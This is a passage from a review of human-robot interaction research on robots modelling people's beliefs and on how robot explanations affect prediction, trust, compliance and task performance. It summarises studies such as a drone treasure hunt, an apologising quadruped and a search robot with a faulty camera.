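The models also attributed many beliefs to the speakers without evidence. Each model did this between 446 and 1,510 times across the six conversations, compared with 233 times for people who worked from the same transcripts. But those people made many other errors, so part of the difficulty is following a search without seeing it.

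The counts are rough because language models also made the comparisons. When the researchers checked one conversation by hand, 73% to 88% of the errors flagged in the models' records were real, compared with only 52% of those flagged in the people's records. The test used o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma, and much stronger models have appeared since.

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, had found a more basic weakness in GPT-4. They wanted to know whether a robot could use a language model to check how a plan would look to a person. In 20 situations, GPT-4 judged whether an observer would find the robot's behaviour explicable, legible, predictable or deliberately ambiguous. Its answers were similar to those of 100 human participants.

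The researchers then added a sentence saying that the observer could not see the robot, and offered "can't say" as an answer. GPT-4 gave the right answer in only one of the 20 cases. When 20 people watched a blurred video of one of these situations, 75% chose "can't say". A version of GPT-4 that accepts images reported that it could not see the robot in the video, but still got the question wrong.

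These results are now mainly of historical interest. The method is still useful, because a model may judge ordinary situations well but fail to account for what the observer can see. Designers could run the same check on any model a robot uses to predict people's reactions.

### Feedback that reflects a mistaken belief

A robot can also misread people by assuming they know what its actions will do. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang tested how people's beliefs about dynamics, or what happens when an agent acts, affect the feedback they give. Their 211 participants helped plan routes for an elf on a grid with holes. Everyone had the same goal of getting the elf to a cookie without a fall. The researchers told some participants that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes.

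Participants gave feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging a route into a new shape, and placing obstacles that made the elf replan. They never saw the elf carry out a plan, so its success or failure could not change their beliefs.

People who read that the ground was slippery thought slipping was more likely and favoured routes further from the holes. Their beliefs about slipping accounted for a little over half of the instructions' effect when the game showed grass, and about a third when it showed ice. The pattern held for all three kinds of feedback. The researchers assigned the instructions at random but could only measure the beliefs, so the share of the effect due to beliefs is less certain than the overall effect.

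A robot that assumed everyone knew the ground was stable would conclude from this feedback that some people dislike short routes. The robot scouts in the study by Yuan and colleagues would have the same problem outside the game. If someone rejected a trip to a suspicious device because they wrongly thought the device would explode, the scouts would infer that the person cared little about investigating devices.

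### Whether robots need to infer beliefs at all

Jung (2026) argues in *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* that researchers have focused too much on inferring hidden mental states. In Jung's view, much of the field assumes that mental states cause behaviour, that an observer can work back from the behaviour to the mental states, and that the behaviour and its context contain everything the observer needs. Drawing on research into conversation and social interaction, Jung argues that people usually establish what an action means by responding to it. A raised hand becomes a greeting when the other person waves back. If the other person looks puzzled, the first can try something else, and neither has to work out what the other believes.

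Jung wants robots to learn how to start an interaction, keep it going and repair it when something goes wrong. Each action would partly test how the person responds. The search drone, for example, could turn its arrow slightly and watch the person. If they turned too, the drone would continue, and if they stopped, it would show them why the path had changed. The drone would not estimate the person's beliefs, so it could not be misled by a wrong estimate.

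A person may also have no expectation for the robot to estimate. Someone following an arrow may have no view about where it will point next until it moves. On Jung's account, a robot that tries to recover the person's expected path would then be looking for something that forms only through the interaction. This objection is deeper than the difficulty of measuring beliefs, because better sensors would not solve it.

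Jung accepts that theory of mind has brought major advances, but argues that there is a limit to the social situations it will enable robots to handle. The paper reports no experiment. As an example of coordination without modelling internal states, it cites a 2016 system for self-driving cars that interact with human drivers. But that system predicts what drivers will do by assuming that they maximise a reward function learned from data, which is a simple model of what they want.

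Researchers who model beliefs can reply that some mistaken beliefs do not show in the interaction until it is too late. Shaheen and colleagues point out that someone who wrongly thinks an action is dangerous may never let the robot try it, and so never see that it is safe. Even a robot that adapts to the person may mistake the fear for a preference. The rescue commander might likewise send someone towards P16 without hesitating, and a robot that waited for hesitation would then give no warning.

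A person's reaction also shows that something is wrong without showing what. If a person stops when the arrow turns, they may not know about a new sensor reading, or they may know about it and distrust the sensor. A robot can sometimes ask, or wait for a question as the assistive arm of Besch and colleagues does, but in an emergency there may not be time. The card-sorting study gives this argument some support, since messages about the teacher's apparent beliefs helped more than ordinary statements at matched moments. The study did not include a learner that responded to signs of confusion and tried again, which would have made it a fairer test of Jung's proposal.

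### An experiment to separate the two views

An experiment could extend Callaghan and colleagues' design by varying what prompts an explanation and what it contains. People would follow a drone's arrows through a maze while new sensor readings changed the path. Each person would work with one of four drones.

| What prompts an explanation | The drone explains the latest change | The drone corrects the belief it thinks is false |
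|---|---|---|
| The person hesitates, turns back or refuses | Drone A | Drone B |
| The drone estimates that the person has a false belief | Drone C | Drone D |

Drone A would rely only on interaction, while Drone D would rely on its model of the person's beliefs. To give Jung's view a fair test, Drone A should also be able to make small test moves and try another explanation if the first did not help. The researchers would keep the number of explanations roughly equal across the four groups.

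Some false beliefs in the maze would make people hesitate before any harm was done. Others would stay hidden, such as a mistaken belief that a side passage was open, which would not matter until the drone's battery ran out and the person had to find their own way back. At several points, participants would draw the route they expected so that the researchers could check the drones' estimates.

If people did as well with Drone A as with Drone D on both kinds of belief, the model of their beliefs would be unnecessary, at least in this task. If Drone A matched Drone D only when false beliefs made people hesitate, robots would need such a model mainly for mistakes that become apparent late. If Drone D produced the best results even though its estimates did not match the routes people drew, its advantage would have to come from something other than knowing what they expected.

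## Whether explanations bring understanding or only compliance

A drone could estimate a person's expectations correctly and explain a new path at the right moment, and the person might still just follow its suggestion without learning anything about how it chooses paths. An explanation can affect how well people predict the robot, how much they trust it, how often they follow it, and how well they do the task, and any of these can change without the others.

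Someone in the mine search who turns whenever the arrow turns complies perfectly, even if they have no idea what would make it turn again. If the drone is reliable, they will also finish quickly, though they may not trust it much. Someone else might predict the drone well because they have noticed its mistakes, and follow it less for that reason.

Researchers can test prediction by asking people what the robot will do next, trust with a questionnaire, compliance by counting compliant moves, and performance by scoring the task. Many studies instead ask people whether they understand the robot, but confidence was a poor guide to knowledge among the care staff Gebellí and colleagues tested. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which compared several kinds of explanation in a study of 286 people, reports that the field has no standard measure or experimental protocol. This may be one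 reason results vary so much. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review covering 20 papers on explanations, reports that explanations raised trust and reliance in several studies, but in others they slowed people down, added to their mental load or left trust unchanged.

### Four ways to justify a new path

In the larger experiment of their 2023 paper, Luebbers and colleagues measured trust, compliance and performance. They recruited 104 people online and analysed the games of 91, excluding players who found no treasure or often sat idle.

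The players looked for 25 treasures in a maze of 18 by 27 squares. They played two rounds of 60 turns, and on each turn they either moved one square or dug where they stood. Each treasure earned them five cents on top of a $3 fee. Drones flew over the maze taking noisy readings. A green line showed the path the drones recommended, and an orange X marked where the player should dig next.

When the advice changed enough to trigger the timing rule, the old path appeared in grey and the player received a justification. Policy-based justifications compare the results of following the old and new paths, while environment-based ones show the evidence about the maze that changed the advice. Either kind can be local, covering only the next treasure, or global, covering the whole game or the whole map. The figures in these examples are illustrative.

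| Justification | Example |
|---|---|
| Policy, local | The new path should take 6 moves to find a treasure, compared with 11 for the old one. |
| Policy, global | The new path should lead to 9 treasures overall, compared with 7 for the old one. |
| Environment, local | The map shows that the chance of treasure at the old X has dropped from 60% to 15%, while at the new X it has risen from 30% to 55%. |
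| Environment, global | The map shows the same percentages on a heatmap of the whole maze, which is redder where treasure is more likely. |

Both environment-based displays alternated between the old and new probabilities every 1.5 seconds. Each player saw only one kind of justification, except for a control group of 19 who saw none. The main results combine the local and global versions.

| | Policy | Environment | None |
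|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 83% | 73% | 71% |
| Treasures found | 8.9 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| Seconds per move | 1.35 | 2.06 | 1.90 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.05 | 5.03 | 4.87 |
| Perceived intelligence of the drones (1 to 7) | 4.73 | 5.47 | 5.27 |
| How informative and understandable the justifications were (1 to 7) | 4.28 | 5.20 | not applicable |

Players who received policy-based justifications followed the drones' advice significantly more and found significantly more treasures than either of the other groups. Players who received environment-based justifications did not differ significantly on either measure from those who received none. Across all players, compliance correlated with treasures found at 0.77, because the drones' advice was good.

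The group that followed the drones most gave them the lowest trust ratings, significantly lower than the environment-based group's. Neither kind of justification raised trust significantly above the control group's level. The ratings come from 80 players, after the researchers dropped 11 surveys that failed attention checks or looked like random clicking.

Luebbers and colleagues think that policy-based justifications encourage passive thinking, because they leave players little to question, while environment-based ones encourage active thinking. The times per move fit this account. On turns with a justification, players took 2.9 seconds per move when it was environment-based and 1.7 seconds when it was policy-based. But players had to wait up to 1.5 seconds for the second set of probabilities to appear, which may explain part of the difference.

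Players found the environment-based justifications easier to understand, but the study did not ask them to predict what the drones would recommend next. It therefore shows that the two kinds of justification feel different and affect behaviour differently, but not whether either one improved anyone's model of the drones.

### The turns when the advice changed

The overall compliance rates include the many turns when the path changed little, so they are a poor test of whether justifications persuade people when the advice surprises them. Luebbers and colleagues also report compliance on the turns that triggered the timing rule. In the control group, the program recorded those turns but showed no justification.

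| | Policy | Environment | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance on all turns | 83% | 73% | 71% |
| Compliance when the advice changed sharply | 56% | 45% | 49% |
| Drop in percentage points | 28 | 28 | 22 |

Compliance fell in every group, and the drop was no smaller with a justification than without one. On these turns, compliance was significantly higher with policy-based justifications than with environment-based ones, but neither kind differed significantly from no justification.

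The rule selects turns on which the new path departs sharply from the old one, so compliance would probably fall on those turns whatever the drones displayed. The drop is therefore not evidence that justifications reduce compliance. Comparing the groups on the selected turns is fairer, and the policy-based group was seven points above the control group on those turns. The control group had so few players that the study could have missed a real benefit of that size.

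Still, most of the policy-based group's advantage seems to have come from turns on which the rule did not trigger. If it triggered as often as in the researchers' timing study, on five turns out of 21, compliance on the other turns would have been about 92% with policy-based justifications, 82% with environment-based ones and 77% with none. A player who hesitates at a new path may accept it a move or two later, after having time to consider the sentence about its benefits. Reading several such sentences may also make people more willing to follow the drones in general.

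The selected turns may also have differed between groups. A player who leaves the path receives a new one from their new position, and this change can trigger the rule. The control group apparently never saw the old path in grey, so players who received a justification also had a reminder of the route they were giving up. An experiment that showed every group the same changes of advice and the grey path would remove both problems. The study gives good evidence that policy-based justifications raise compliance over a whole game, but weak evidence that they help people through a switchback.

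### Predicting a robot and looking away from it

People who trust a robot can take their eyes off it, so attention is another way to measure trust. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, had 60 people play the video game Snake while a small robot crossed a picture map beside them. They had to press a button whenever the robot entered a certain kind of square, such as one with a comet on it. Half of them learned that the robot was programmed to avoid those squares.

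On the first two of three maps, people who had heard this explanation tended to press more keys in the game and lose less often. The difference disappeared by the third map, presumably because everyone had become familiar with the robot. People who heard the explanation paid more attention to the game but were no slower to report the robot's errors. The evidence is fairly weak because the differences on individual maps fell just short of significance.

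The explanation did not raise people's ratings of trust, and Rosenthal and Carter conclude that questionnaires are not sensitive enough to detect small changes. But ratings on the same questionnaires fell after the robot made an error. The explanation may instead have changed how people divided their attention without changing their trust, because a supervisor who knows which squares the robot should avoid knows when to look up.

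In *The Impact of Route Descriptions on Human Expectations for Robot Navigation* (2022), Rosenthal, Vichivanives and Carter gave people a description of a robot's path and measured how well they could predict the path, how much attention they paid to the robot while doing another task, and how predictable and trustworthy they found it. The type of description affected how well people predicted the path. Concise descriptions that readers did not have to translate in their heads, for example from the robot's point of view to their own, freed the most attention for the other task. The study shows that people can use a good description to anticipate a route, but not that they could anticipate the next route without one, which would require knowing how the robot chooses its routes.

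### Reasons and apologies after a disappointment

After a robot has let someone down, researchers most often measure trust. In the firefighting game in *When Robots Say No*, the robot turned down a request for help by saying either that it was busy or that it first had to help someone leave the building. Players' trust ratings during the game recovered more if they had heard the fuller reason.

A longer questionnaire, given before and after the game, supports this less clearly. Trust fell by 6.4 points among players who heard only that the robot was busy and by 5.8 points among those who heard why. Only the first drop was statistically significant, which the paper takes as a sign that the explanation worked, but the two drops are almost the same size. "I'm busy" is also rather curt, so tone may account for some of the difference in recovery.

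Players had to use the robot because some fires required both the player and the robot. The study therefore cannot show whether players who regained their trust in the robot would have relied on it more, given a choice.

The reason a robot gives can matter more than whether the explanation is informative. *When Robots Say No* describes a 2024 study by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's directions during a navigation task. Trust recovered best when the robot blamed outside circumstances and worst when it blamed its own lack of integrity. A designer who measured only trust would conclude that robots should always blame circumstances, even when they were not the cause.

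An apology contains even less information about the robot. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people worked with a four-legged robot that fetched foam bricks in one task and counted them in another. The robot succeeded, then failed, then showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

| Trust (0 to 100) | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
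|---|---|---|
| After success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| Share of the lost trust regained | 44% | 38% |

In the fetching task, ratings of the robot's warmth returned to the high 70s after the apology, while ratings of its competence rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s. People therefore seem to have separated liking the robot from believing it was competent, though not completely, because its competence ratings rose even though it had done nothing competent since the failure.

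Every participant received the apology, so some of this recovery might have come with time alone. The researchers also asked participants whether they would give the robot a similar task again, which comes closer to measuring reliance than a trust score does.

### Which outcomes each study measured

Research on spaceflight tends to measure more outcomes at once. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) compared explanation types in a simulator and measured performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference. Situation awareness is the closest of these to prediction, because it includes understanding what may happen next.

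*Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* studies people who diagnose spacecraft faults with an AI system's help. They performed worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, and the most detailed explanations were particularly helpful in those cases. The study measured trust and reliance separately from performance.

| Study | Prediction or understanding | Trust | Following the robot or AI | Task performance |
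|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luebbers and colleagues, treasure hunt | Self-rated | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rosenthal and Carter, Snake game | Self-rated | Yes | – | Yes |
| Path prediction, 2022 | Tested | Yes | – | Attention to a second task |
| *When Robots Say No* | – | Yes | – | – |
| Naderi and colleagues | – | Yes | Willingness to delegate again | – |
| Boyer and colleagues | Situation awareness | Yes | – | Yes |
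| *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Trust is the only outcome that all of these studies measured, but it is a weak substitute for the other outcomes. In the treasure hunt, for example, the group with the best results gave the drones the lowest trust ratings.

### Persuading people to follow a wrong robot

Luebbers and colleagues recommend choosing the justification according to who is likely to make better decisions. They suggest policy-based justifications when the robot is highly competent, when the person is not, or when the person must decide quickly. If the robot is less reliable or the person is an expert, they suggest environment-based justifications, which give people information to judge for themselves. Luebbers describes the general aim as getting people to accept a robot's guidance with little effort where the robot is confident, and to think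 harder where it is not.

A simple calculation shows why relative competence matters. Suppose people follow a robot on a share c of their decisions but cannot tell its good advice from its bad. If the robot is right with probability q, and people who go their own way are right with probability h, then

share of right decisions = c × q + (1 − c) × h

Raising c helps only if q is greater than h. Suppose h is 60% and compliance rises from 71% to 83%, the rates in the treasure hunt with no justification and with policy-based justification. If the robot is right 90% of the time, the share of right decisions rises from 81% to 85%. If the robot is right only 40% of the time, the share falls from 46% to 43%.

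The treasure hunt tested only relatively reliable drones. Luebbers and colleagues acknowledge that players would probably have relied too much on less reliable ones and performed significantly worse. Their advice about less reliable robots is therefore an extrapolation. The spacecraft results are consistent with it, since detailed explanations helped most when the AI system was uncertain.

They also propose a headset display that would switch between the two kinds of justification according to the drone's confidence. This would work only if the drone's confidence were accurate. Otherwise, the drone could choose the more persuasive kind when it was confident but wrong. The most persuasive version in the study, the global policy-based one, also used the least exact numbers. The program could estimate the moves to the next treasure fairly well, but it used only a rule of thumb to estimate the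 total that each path would bring, and players had no way to check that estimate.

People can over-rely on robots even without a persuasive argument. Naderi and colleagues note that in studies of emergency evacuation, people under pressure have sometimes followed unreliable robots. Training doesn't seem to protect people much either. *The Who in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) compared how people with and without a background in AI perceive explanations. Participants watched virtual robots, and VentureBeat's *Even experts are too quick to rely on AI explanations, study finds* (2021) reports that even the experts relied on explanations too readily.

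Compliance alone cannot distinguish over-reliance from good judgment. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of people who use AI to detect cyberattacks on drones, uses two measures that can. Both compare a person's decisions before and after seeing the AI's advice:

- Relative positive AI reliance is the share of cases in which people switch to the right answer, out of those where they start out wrong and the AI is right.
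- Relative positive self-reliance is the share of cases in which people keep the right answer, out of those where they start out right and the AI is wrong.

Someone who accepts all advice scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second. Researchers would need two things to calculate both measures for a treasure hunt: players' own choices, recorded before they see the path, and some bad advice from the drones.

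### A robot with a faulty camera

In *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) included a robot that sometimes gave bad advice. Players searched eight buildings in a simulated town with a robot that scanned each one and declared it safe or dangerous. Putting on protective gear took time, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal and restarted the mission. One version of the robot was always right, while the other had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so it sometimes called a dangerous building safe.

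The robot gave its verdict either alone or with one of three explanations: the readings of two sensors, the readings of three sensors, or its confidence, such as 78%. The researchers analysed data from 202 people. With the perfect robot, explanations made no significant difference to people's trust, their sense of understanding the robot, or their performance. With the faulty robot, explanations made a large difference if they helped people decide what to do.

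| Faulty robot | Verdict only | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding (1 to 7) | 3.66 | 4.46 | 5.71 | 5.51 |
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Recommendations followed | 74.2% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 84.6% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
| Missions completed | 52.2% | 43.0% | 93.7% | 97.0% |

The two sensors were a chemical detector and the faulty camera, so people learned nothing from a report of no gunmen. The third sensor was a microphone, which could pick up a suspicious conversation when the camera detected nobody.

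These figures also show how people treated the robot's mistakes. Following good advice counts both as following the robot and as a correct decision, so it cancels out when the share of recommendations followed is subtracted from the share of correct decisions. The difference is the share of all decisions in which people refused bad advice minus the share in which they took it. With the verdict alone, it is −2.3 percentage points, so people took bad advice slightly more often than they refused it. With three sensors it is +5.5, and with confidence +7.3. The helpful explanations seem to have made people more selective, even though overall compliance was, if anything, higher.

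A trust questionnaire alone would have given a more worrying picture. The helpful explanations increased trust in the faulty robot's ability, although its camera worked no better than before. The trust score rose to just over 6, close to the perfect robot's average of 6.46.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Wang and colleagues added the two helpful explanations in a second round of the study, after the first round had shown little benefit from the two-sensor kind. And all 18 people they excluded for incomplete data had been in groups that received explanations. But the differences in missions completed are so large that these problems are unlikely to account for all of them.

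People who heard only the robot's confidence felt they understood its decisions about as well as people who heard three sensor readings. Wang and colleagues find this concerning, because a percentage gives no information about how the robot works. It helped people decide when to put on protective gear, but they could not have learned from it that the camera needed repair.
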